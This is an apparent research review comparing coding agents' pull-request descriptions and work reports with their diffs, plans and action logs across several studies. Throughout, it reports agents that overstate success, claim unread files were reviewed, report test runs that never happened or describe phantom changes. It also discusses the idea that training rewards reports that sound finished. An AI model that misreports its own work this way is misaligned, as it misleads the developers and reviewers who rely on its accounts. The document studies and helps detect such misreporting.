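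## Pull-request descriptions compared with their diffs

Coding agents post thousands of pull-request descriptions on GitHub, where anyone can compare them with the code. Reviewers actually read these descriptions, but researchers usually have only the final text and the final diff, so they can count mismatches more easily than they can explain them. Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents, drawn from AIDev, a public data set of agents' work on GitHub. All the pull requests were closed, whether merged or not, and belonged to projects with more than 100 stars. By their measure, 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code.

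### How the score works

The measure is a similarity score between 0 and 1, which combines three signals:

s = 0.3 · s_scope + 0.4 · s_file + 0.3 · s_task

- s_scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code.
- s_file measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed.
- s_task measures whether the wording fits the request's task label, such as bug fix or new feature.

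Gong and colleagues flagged every description that scored below 0.61. With these weights, a description that fails completely on file types scores at most 0.60, so it is always flagged. A description that fails only on length or only on the task label can still score 0.70 and pass.

To set the threshold, two of the researchers labeled 600 descriptions as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, with strong agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.892). They then chose the value that best separated the misaligned descriptions from the rest. In this sample, about three quarters of the flagged descriptions were misaligned (precision 0.742), and the score flagged just over half of the misaligned ones (recall 0.548). These ratios are consistent with the score flagging 23 of 42 misaligned descriptions and 8 that were not misaligned.

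The true share of misaligned descriptions is therefore probably above 1.7%. It would be about 2.4% if the same precision and recall held for all 23,247 requests, or about 4.6% if the 19 misses were typical of unflagged descriptions. Both estimates are uncertain because the researchers spread the sample across agents, tasks and score ranges instead of drawing it purely at random. They also tried an embedding model, which represents texts as numbers and compares them. It flagged 60% of all requests, but only about 8% of its flags in the labeled sample were correct.

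The differences between agents are more reliable than the overall rate, because the agents ranked in the same order when the researchers varied the threshold between 0.55 and 0.65.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
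| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Copilot wrote about 12% of the pull requests but received 58% of the flags, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many Copilot requests the data set contains. The score flagged 2.1% of bug fixes.

### The parser description passes

The false description of the parser fix would probably score close to 1. Its two sentences are a reasonable length for two added lines, it mentions no tests or documentation, and its wording suits a bug fix. Replacing "both copies" with "the copy in parse_header" would make the description true but hardly change the score, because no signal depends on which function received the check.

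An accurate description could score worse. If the model had added, "I have not written tests or updated the documentation," software that looks for words such as "tests" but ignores the "not" would lower the file signal and might flag the description. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions.

Even a perfect detector might not count the parser description towards the 1.7%. Most of the description is true, so an annotator could reasonably label it "partially aligned", and the researchers grouped partially aligned descriptions with aligned ones when calculating this rate. The rate mainly covers gross mismatches, such as a pull request that is described as adding tests but changes no test file. It provides very little information about how often one wrong word overstates the coverage of a security fix.

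### What counts as a phantom change

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partially aligned or misaligned descriptions by hand into eight categories, which GPT-5.2 had drafted and two annotators had refined. Phantom changes made up 45.4% of these descriptions and 53.5% of those for bug fixes. Another 22.0% of the 432 understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

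These are shares of the mismatches, not of all descriptions, and they depend on how the researchers found the mismatches. The 432 mismatches came from a pool of 974 descriptions, 374 of which were included only because the score had flagged them. The score's most heavily weighted signal detects claims about tests that nobody wrote, so the pool probably contains too many phantom changes of that kind and too few errors like the false "both".

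A phantom change is a rationalization only if the model wrote it to justify a diff that was already settled. The eight categories identify what is wrong with a description but not when the agent wrote it. The paper's advice suggests that some of these descriptions came before the code. Gong and colleagues give reviewers quick checks for empty diffs and markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "[Failed]", and tell users to verify that the agent committed its changes.

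Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, examined AIDev pull requests that are labeled "test" but touch no test file. In a manual sample, about a third of them changed no files. If the description of one of these empty requests claims new tests, it can't be justifying the code, because there is none. It more likely describes a plan the agent didn't carry out or edits it never saved.

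### When Copilot writes its description

Copilot opens its pull request before pushing its changes, as GitHub's documentation describes. Consistent with this, Haque and colleagues found that in 99% of the Copilot requests that contain tests, the commits present when the request opened had not changed any files. For the other four agents, they could treat the commits made before the request opened as the first submission.

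Copilot's description at that early stage mostly restates the task. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests from August to November 2025, all of which began with a developer assigning an issue. The first description contains a plan with a checklist of steps, the issue report, and any extra instructions from the developer. Copilot then updates the text as it works. For the parser, the words "parse_header and parse_body" would therefore appear in the description before Copilot had changed any code.

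Later updates may replace those words. GitHub first announced revisions during review on 30 July 2025. The agents' requests in this part of AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025 (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026, *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*), so nearly all the Copilot requests that Gong and colleagues studied are older than that feature. If a session crashes or runs out of time, Copilot may also never write the closing summary that GitHub described in November 2025, which leaves the plan as the description.

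Leftover plans would explain several of Copilot's results. It had the highest rate of flagged descriptions, and 74.0% of its classified mismatches were phantom changes, whereas Cursor and Devin more often understated what they had changed. Only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests were merged, as one would expect if many were unfinished.

This evidence is circumstantial, because Copilot differs from the other agents in more than the order of writing. Sohail and colleagues also excluded only 49 requests (under 1%, far below 8.7%) because a session had ended before Copilot did any work. But that count leaves out sessions that broke off halfway and comes from a later version of the product, so it doesn't rule out leftover plans.

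GitHub keeps earlier versions of each description, so a researcher could check whether each phantom change was first claimed before or after the code was committed. If the claim appeared before the first code change and was never edited, it is a leftover plan. If it first appeared in the closing summary, the model wrote it after the code was finished, so the order of writing can't explain the error. Comparing Copilot's rate before and after July 2025 would also help, although GitHub probably changed the underlying models in the same period.

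Even a clear result from such a test would show only the order of writing, not the model's reasoning. Suppose a leftover plan lists checks for both copies, but Copilot reached its time limit after adding the check to parse_header. The plan and the diff don't show why Copilot began with parse_header, or whether it would have described the partial fix accurately in a closing summary. The plan may well have led to the one check that was added, so it could even be a partly faithful account of what caused the diff.

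Comparing a description with its diff also misses invented reasons. In *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT an Android change from March 2010 that replaced a call to `deactivate()` with a call to `close()`. ChatGPT summarized the change correctly but added that `deactivate()` was no longer the right method in the current version of Android. Android did not retire that method until July 2012, and the developer's own message described an old copy-and-paste bug. ChatGPT was guessing at someone else's motive, since it had not written the change, but a model could explain its own diff in the same way. Lopes and colleagues found the error only by checking the history of the project and of Android.

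### Why projects rarely merge the flagged requests

Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. For bug fixes, the figures were 17.7% and 73.6%. The association remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change, the number of files, the task type and the agent. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, but state that an observational study like theirs can't establish the cause.

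Much of the gap comes from Copilot. Without it, the merge rates calculated from the paper's counts are about 62% for flagged requests and 83% for the others. The difference was statistically significant for Codex but not for Cursor, Devin or Claude Code, which had few flagged requests.

Unfinished work could cause both the mismatch and the rejection. If an agent stops before writing any code, its description is false and there is nothing to merge. If it completes only part of a fix, a reviewer who finds no check in parse_body has good reason to reject the patch even if the description is accurate. The regression did not include a measure of task completion, and the number of changed lines is a poor substitute.

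The review activity also fits this explanation slightly better than lost trust. Flagged requests received an average of 0.42 reviews, against 0.74 for the others, and fewer comments. These differences are small, but if false descriptions had mainly confused reviewers, the flagged requests might have drawn more discussion. Fewer reviews would make sense if developers closed many of these requests without examining them.

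Studies of rejected fixes list many causes unrelated to the description. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 18.1% of the unmerged fixes had failed tests, and 9.2% were closed automatically after long inactivity. A few had no substantive code changes or ended with an agent error. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes cases where Copilot had reached its limit on model requests. The counts from Gong and colleagues imply that only about 6% of the unmerged bug fixes had flagged descriptions, so those descriptions could explain at most that share of the rejections.

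Among merged requests, flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for the others. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 wasted hours per request, but this is elapsed time, and a request may spend most of it waiting. Copilot's flagged requests merged faster on average than its others (24.0 hours compared with 70.2), but there were only eight of them, so the difference could easily be chance.

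An experiment could separate these explanations. All reviewers would receive the same diff, half with an accurate description and half with a false one. If they rejected the change more often with the false description, the description would be the cause. The parser fix would be a useful case because the false "both" might have the opposite effect and persuade reviewers to accept an incomplete patch.

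### How often human messages fail a similar check

The 1.7% rate is hard to judge without a human rate to compare it with. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides one as a by-product of building a test set for tools that detect inconsistency. The researchers started with 50,000 human-written commit messages from Apache projects. For each commit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a new message from the diff, then judged whether it meant the same as the developer's. The researchers kept 32,160 messages and removed 17,840 (35.7%) as potential errors.

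The two studies used different tests, so their results don't show that people misdescribe their code twenty times as often as agents do. A human message passed only if Claude found it equivalent in meaning to Claude's own, whereas the score used by Gong and colleagues requires only rough agreement on length, file types and task. A developer who truthfully wrote "Fix the crash that the payments team reported" would probably fail Claude's check, because the diff contains nothing about a payments team. Claude's own message could also be wrong. The researchers who used Claude checked by hand only a sample of the messages they had deliberately falsified, not the human messages they removed. A commit message also covers a single commit, while a pull-request description may have to summarize many.

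Other work on human messages doesn't give a better estimate of how often they contain false statements. Tian and colleagues reported a rate of 44%, but for omissions. Lopes and colleagues compared 108 human messages with their diffs and found many that were incomplete, inaccurate or wrong, but did not give a count.

Two studies apply the same measure to agents and people, though neither counts false descriptions. Pham and Ghaleb had a small model write a commit message from each diff, then measured how similar the real message was to it. Agents' messages scored higher than people's (median similarity 0.72 against 0.68). People scored slightly higher on pull-request descriptions (0.88 against 0.86), but that measure compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code, so an agent that made the same false claim in both would score well.

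*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* compares pull-request descriptions directly with their diffs. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents scored slightly higher than humans, 0.936 against 0.929. The comparison covers only merged requests, which would exclude 226 of the 234 Copilot requests that Gong and colleagues flagged.

AIDev also contains 6,618 pull requests by people. Applying the score from Gong and colleagues to those requests and labeling a sample by hand would give a much fairer comparison. That comparison would have to treat drafts separately, because people also open pull requests before the code is ready and forget to update the description.

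## Agents' reports compared with their plans and action logs

Recordings of whole coding sessions often show what an agent intended before it wrote the code, which a finished diff and its description don't. SWE-chat is a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who agreed to have a tool record them. Most used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The recordings contain the agent's messages and tool calls, so researchers can check whether its final report matches what it did or what it had planned.

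*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' reports with their plans and action logs in 5,851 sessions with about 356,000 tool calls. If a report depends more on the plan than on the work, it should resemble the plan most clearly when the agent departed from the plan.

### Plan, log and report as sequences

To compare prose with tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich convert the plan, the log and the report into sequences of actions, each labeled with one of six types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK, ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or other agents) and OTHER. A language model extracts the planned steps and the claims from the agent's messages, and cue words in each one then determine its type. A tool call's type is based on the tool's name and the command.

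Their two main measures use the longest common subsequence, or LCS. This is the longest series of items that occurs in both sequences in the same order, though other items may come in between. With P for the plan, L for the log, R for the report and |P| for the number of steps in the plan, the measures are:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 when it contains none. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

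Suppose an agent plans to read the parser, add a length check to parse_header and parse_body, and run the tests. It reads two files, adds the check to parse_header, looks at parse_body and stops. It then reports that it read the parser, added the length check and ran the tests.

| Text | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE, READ |
| Report | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |

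The plan and the log share the sequence READ, WRITE, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. All three actions in the report appear in the plan in the same order, but only READ, WRITE appears in the log. Repair is therefore 3/3 − 2/3, or about +0.33, which is positive because the agent reported a test run that it had planned but never carried out.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate divergence for 2,646 sessions and repair for 2,327, because the rest lacked a recoverable plan or one of the other records. Divergence averaged 0.36. Median repair was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had positive repair, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair tended to rise with divergence (rank correlation 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Median repair was negative in sessions that followed the plan exactly, while reports in the most divergent sessions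 resembled the plan more than the log.

The researchers conclude that when an agent has abandoned its plan, its report drifts back towards that plan. They add that they can't tell from their data whether the drift is intentional, or whether it comes from training, a habit of summarizing around the plan, or something else.

### How much of the trend comes from the formulas

When divergence is zero, the whole plan appears in the log in order. Anything in the report that matches the plan then also matches the log, so repair can't be above zero. The median in that group was therefore almost guaranteed to be negative, and we can learn little from it about how agents write reports.

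The same restriction applies more loosely at higher divergence. If the log lacks two of the planned steps, the report can match at most two more actions in the plan than in the log. In general:

Repair ≤ Divergence × |P| / |R|

At the study's median lengths of six planned steps and four claims, repair can be at most 0.15 when divergence is 0.1 and at most 0.75 when divergence is 0.5. The higher ceiling doesn't necessarily raise average repair, because a report that listed only actions from the log, in the right order, would have zero or negative repair at any divergence.

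However, a trend can also appear even if plans have no effect on reports. Suppose every agent ends every session with "I made the fix and ran the tests", which is coded as WRITE, EXECUTE. If the agent in the parser example had carried out its whole plan, this report would have a repair of 0. In the session where it skipped the tests, the same report has a repair of 2/2 − 1/2 = +0.5, which is higher than the value for the more detailed report above. The wording is identical in both cases, so the increase in repair comes from the missing EXECUTE in the log, which also raises divergence.

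Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether sequence length explained the trend. Adjusting for the lengths of all three sequences lowered the slope only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. This is good evidence against the possibility that unusually long plans or short reports produced the result. The adjustment doesn't address the overlap between the two formulas, or the effect on both when a log lacks a certain type of action.

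A shuffled baseline would deal with these problems better. Researchers could pair each session's plan and log with a report of similar length from another session, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. Any trend in the shuffled data would come from the formulas and from the way agents usually write reports. Only a correlation clearly above that baseline would be evidence that reports follow their own session's plan.

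Even then, some of the resemblance between the plan and the report might come from how the texts are coded. "Verify the length check" could count as EXECUTE in both, while the log contains only a READ because the agent just looked at the check. Shuffling would remove only part of this effect, since an agent may repeat a verb from its own plan.

The study also identifies plans only roughly. It combines early task lists with remarks such as "let me run the tests", which an agent may make after most of the edits. In sessions with both, the lists and remarks agreed poorly (F1 of 0.275, where 1 is perfect). In a manual check of 171 steps extracted by a model, 33 were not in the source text.

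### False reports that fit the log

Action types don't record what an edit contains. If an agent edits parse_header twice but reports guarding both functions, the log and the report are both coded as WRITE, WRITE, so the false report counts as a match.

One of the real sessions had a similar problem. The agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands in its log were text searches through the test files. Searches run as commands count as EXECUTE, so the false claim still fits the log's sequence. The study therefore tests whether reports follow the planned order of activities, not whether a model describes its diff according to what it meant to write.

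Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the average work report referred to only 9.4% of the actions in its log, mostly because reports are short. Each claim could match only one action, so a typical report, with a median of four claims for 59 actions, could cover at most about 7%. A commit message also doesn't need to list every file the agent opened.

The researchers had also hoped to measure false claims by using a language model to assess whether the log supported each claim. On a sample of 99 claims, the model marked 67% as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36%. The researchers reported that the model had failed this check and drew no conclusions from its labels.

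### Claims that fit the goal but not the code

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started with SWE-chat conversations in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared these claims with the session records and sorted 339 of them into four categories. A claim could belong to more than one category.

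| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some controls on the page had not changed |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do files, when the directory held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | A suspected cause of silent audio, presented as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A new fix described as part of a pull request that had merged an hour earlier |

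In one case of overstated success, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables at startup and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked at its routine again and found that the routine threw away every block of SQL database commands because each block began with a comment, so the new calls ran without creating any tables.

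In another case, the task was to restore earlier work sessions on a code branch without listing sessions that already belonged to the main branch. The agent added a lookup for the main branch's sessions and a loop to filter them out, and the recorded tests passed. It reported that the function removed those sessions before displaying the list. But when the latest commit contained a saved checkpoint, the function returned before collecting the session identifiers that the filter needed, so it filtered out nothing.

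The startup calls and the filtering loop both exist, so neither claim is a phantom change in the simple sense. The agent correctly described the code it had added but misstated what that code achieved. A reviewer could find everything the report mentions in the new lines and still accept a fix that doesn't work.

Both reports match the goal where the code does not. This could be because the goal shaped the explanation more than the diff did, but an ordinary programming error would produce the same reports. If the agent believed that its calls would create the tables, it probably wrote the calls for that reason and then reported that belief. Its explanation would then be causally faithful but wrong about what the code does. The agent found the fault after the complaint, so it could recognize the problem from the code, but this doesn't show that it had recognized it when it wrote the report.

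Researchers could test this by asking fresh copies of the model to summarize the same code, with the user's goal included in the prompt for half of them. If only the copies given the goal claim that the tables will exist, the goal produced the error. If both groups make the claim, the model is probably misreading the code.

The case most like the parser example is a report of "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip, a small box of help text. In one of them, a button, the agent had imported the tooltip component but never displayed it, so the count included unfinished work, as it did with the two parser functions.

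Most of the 42 faulty technical explanations concern why software behaves as it does, although they resemble post-hoc rationalizations. In 25, the agent asserted a cause that its observations did not isolate, and in 17 it stated an incorrect rule about a tool or program. In the silent-audio case, an earlier assessment had suggested that one component might not be receiving sound, but the agent stated this as fact in its final report. The diagnosis was false or unsupported, and the agent may well have acted on it. Yang and colleagues' categories don't include invented reasons for choosing an edit, and their records would rarely reveal one.

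How Yang and colleagues found these claims also affects the proportions. A claim was counted only if the user challenged it, the agent admitted the mistake, and the records were good enough to check it. A user whose program still crashes has an obvious reason to challenge "fixed", but is unlikely to challenge a plausible reason for an edit that works. The cases also came from a larger collection whose category for false reports centers on premature claims of success. The 69.3% therefore describes challenged and admitted claims, though overstated success may also be the most common error in general.

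### How often developers receive a false report

To get an estimate that didn't depend on complaints, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and selected one report from each where they could, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those.

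A claim is "unfaithful" here if the records contradict it or don't support its full scope, which is closer to descriptive accuracy than to causal faithfulness. Some of these claims may be true but unsupported. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test for it. They left claims unresolved if the records were not enough to judge them, so the 162 reports could be an undercount.

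The paper doesn't report what share of the claims were unfaithful, but the error rates of FaithDetector, the detector it introduces, imply that about 480 of 2,356 were, or one in five.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it counts only false reports that developers objected to. The researchers collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That is about 3,600 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions.

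In one of them, the developer asked the agent to check item by item whether a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra network address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column. If the developer had not tried the feature then, they would have had nothing to complain about, and Tang and colleagues would not have counted the episode.

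False reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Developers' corrections of all kinds became less frequent per message over the same period, so the growing share doesn't show that false reports became more common. The increase was not statistically significant within either code editors or terminal tools. False reports made up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions than in editor sessions (26.66% against 20.36%), and terminal sessions were concentrated later in the period, which could explain some of the overall rise.

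Tang and colleagues also tried to assign causes, but chose "cannot determine" for 48.17% of the false reports. The conversation shows that the agent claimed too much, but usually contains little evidence about why.

These field studies are also not fully independent, because they share a data source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues used it alongside a second source, and Yang and colleagues took both of their samples from it. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, and most of them used the same agent.

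### Agents that skip part of the task

A controlled experiment can ensure that the task is possible and that the log shows whether the agent did it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service or a review of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context. The prompts did not pressure the agent to deceive, and they asked it to report how it had scoped its review. Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code.

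The researchers counted a file as read if one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). For each incomplete review, a separate model then judged whether the agent disclosed the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed the review was complete. The table gives the results for five of the models and for all twelve.

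| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All twelve | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

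The false claims would have misled a user about both how many files the agent had opened and how many defects it was likely to have missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the material, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%.

In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are agents that do part of the work for the main agent. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. But when reviews were still incomplete, the agents hid or denied the gap in 83% to 100% of them, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher with subagents than without. A main agent may have less information about work it delegated, but the results without subagents show that delegation is not the main problem.

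As in the parser case, the agents were asked to cover everything, their logs show they covered only part of it, and they reported covering all of it. This is some of the best evidence that an agent's report can reflect what it was asked to do instead of what it did, even when the task is feasible and the agent's own context contains evidence that contradicts the report. However, the agents reviewed files and did not repair code, so there was no diff to misdescribe. Smyth and colleagues also designed the tasks to require thorough review, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so their rates don't apply to a two-line bug fix.

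The experiment also doesn't show whether the wording of the request caused the false claims. An agent might repeat "all files" from the prompt, lose track of what it has read, or have learned in training that complete-sounding reports earn more reward. To test the first possibility, one could change only the request, asking for either a full review or a sample, and stop the agent after the same set of files each time. If the agent claims a full review only when asked for one, the wording affects the claim.

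If the agents made these errors only because they lost track of what they had read, some agents that had read everything should have reported gaps that did not exist. Smyth and colleagues did not count such reports, because they put every run that touched all the files into one category, regardless of what the agent reported.

A little evidence comes from *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which coding agents had to build, extend or improve other agents. The researchers checked the final reports on building and improving against the coding agents' actions, code and test feedback. These records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, but none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine errors are few, but they all made the work look more complete than it was, which would be unlikely if the errors were random.

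The models in *AgentSWE* included GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and three models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of the agents they built performed badly on new cases, but only 9 of the 61 reports contained contradicted claims. This is probably because the reports were compared with what the builders had seen, not with the agents' later results. A builder could correctly report that its agent passed the example cases even if the agent later failed on new ones.

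Wang and colleagues found more false claims among the agents that the models had extended with new features. In 13 of 33 deliveries, these agents reported outcomes that their logs or stored data contradicted. One extended version of OpenWiki, a documentation agent, left four of its five required output categories empty on every new case and still reported that its run was complete. These claims are less useful as evidence about how models explain their own changes, because the message may come from a line of code that prints "complete" whenever the program reaches the end. Writing that line may be a different kind of mistake from misdescribing a change.

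### Rewards for sounding finished

Smyth and colleagues also favor the grading hypothesis, that training may reward the appearance of completion. Doing the work and claiming to have done it usually go together on easy tasks, but when a task is long and tedious, claiming to have finished it takes far less effort than doing it. They did not test this hypothesis or the other one they consider, that the model always completed its training tasks and so never had to distinguish finishing from reporting that it had finished.

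According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for an earlier model, o3, attributing its false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, either because they claimed the review was complete or because they didn't mention the gap. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because Smyth and colleagues had no version without it for comparison, and their tasks, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete.

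Developers acknowledge the problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models, which score "false completion claims", and Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. They also cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in coding work.

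Other statements about these models compare them with other models. After comparing Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5, Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". In the file reviews, Opus 5 made false claims of completeness less often than Fable 5, but still did so in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. Summaries of two earlier cards also describe improvement. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, mentions better honesty in agentic work, and *Section 4a*, about Claude Mythos Preview, lists a dramatic reduction in misleading claims about the model's own actions. A model can improve greatly on an older one and still make such claims often, especially on long tasks.

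### Why 37% and 1.7% do not conflict

Yang and colleagues found problems in 37.24% of work reports, while Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of pull-request descriptions. Both figures could be correct, and the difference between them doesn't show that agents are more honest or careful on GitHub than in conversation.

| Study | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 work reports | 37.24% |
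| Tang and colleagues | A false report that a developer objected to | 16,118 episodes of pushback | 22.58% |
| Smyth and colleagues | An explicit false claim of full review | 774 incomplete reviews | 52.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | A claim of completion that the records contradict | 61 final reports | 14.8% |
| Gong and colleagues | A gross mismatch in length, file types or task | 23,247 pull-request descriptions | 1.7% |

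Yang and colleagues count a report as wrong if any claim in it fails. The reports in their detector test averaged almost six checkable claims. If only 5% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 26% of six-claim reports would still contain an error. A work report may cover test results, deployments and a diagnosis as well as the code change, which gives the agent more opportunities to be wrong. Many of these claims can't be checked in a diff. For example, "All tests pass" may be false even if the report describes the code perfectly.

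The definitions differ just as much. For Yang and colleagues, one wrong count is enough, so the false "both" in the parser explanation would be included in the 37%, though probably not in the 1.7%.

Yang and colleagues read each report alongside the session records, while Gong and colleagues relied on their automatic score. The two studies also cover different periods and mixes of agents.

We don't know what the rate would be if both studies had used the same method. SWE-chat links sessions to the commits they produced, so researchers could apply Yang and colleagues' definition to the commit message and the work report for the same change, counting only claims about the code. They could also record whether each false claim repeats the user's request, the agent's plan or neither. In the parser example, this would show whether the agent wrote "both" in the permanent commit message or only in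 its closing message to the user, and which earlier text contained the claim.

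## Experiments in checking explanations against the diff

To find out whether a false claim came from the issue report, a researcher can change only the report in the model's context and generate the explanation again. If the error disappears, the report contributed to it. A detector judges an existing explanation, so it can't identify the cause of an error, but it can help show whether the available records were enough to reveal it.

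### Swapping the diff and keeping the issue

For the parser fix, the test could go like this:

1. The researcher prepares three diffs. The partial diff adds the length check to parse_header, the complete diff adds it to both functions, and the unrelated diff corrects a spelling mistake in the program's help text.
2. The researcher combines each diff with the same issue report and the same request for a commit message. The prompt leaves out the model's plan, which could also supply the word "both".
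3. The model writes 100 messages for each diff, each in a fresh call.
4. Someone who can't see which diff a message belongs to records whether it claims a check in parse_body.

The first three columns below give possible results, as the frequency of that claim for each diff.

| Partial diff | Complete diff | Unrelated diff | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | Rare | The model describes the diff |
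| Common | Common | Common | The model restates the issue |
| Common | Common | Rare | The model recognizes the kind of change but gets its extent wrong |

A model could easily notice that a spelling correction has nothing to do with buffers and still write "both" for a diff that makes only half of the repair. An experiment that used only the unrelated diff would miss this error.

To find out whether the issue causes messages to misstate the extent of the change, the researcher also needs messages for the partial diff without the issue. Suppose 60 of 100 messages claim a check in parse_body with the issue, and 5 of 100 do without it. The issue then raises the rate by 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10. If the rate is 95 of 100 for the complete diff with the issue, changing the diff makes a difference of 35 points, so both the issue and the diff affect the claim. This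 comparison is an experimental counterpart to I(E; D | X, P), but for a single claim instead of the whole wording. A general conclusion would require testing many issues.

A fresh call tests how the model describes a diff it is given. In a real session, the context would still contain the model's own edit commands, which would contradict a swapped diff, so the researcher would have to rewrite those too. The model would then see a record of edits it never made. If it explained, "I returned −1 because callers already handle that value," that could not be why it chose −1, because it didn't choose it. The researcher could count these invented reasons without looking inside the model. The count would measure how readily the model justifies edits attributed to it, but not how often it invents reasons for edits it actually made.

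Two earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Khatib and colleagues altered programs and compared the explanations, but they didn't include an issue report that could contradict the code. Ehsani and colleagues removed parts of bug reports but measured the effect on patches, not on explanations. Neither experiment shows what a model writes when the issue names two functions and the diff changes only one.

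### Checking a work report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in more than a third of agents' work reports, also built a tool called FaithDetector to find them. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a report and the relevant earlier session records, but not the user's later complaints. The model identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the researchers' four categories of false claims, which include overstated success.

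For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

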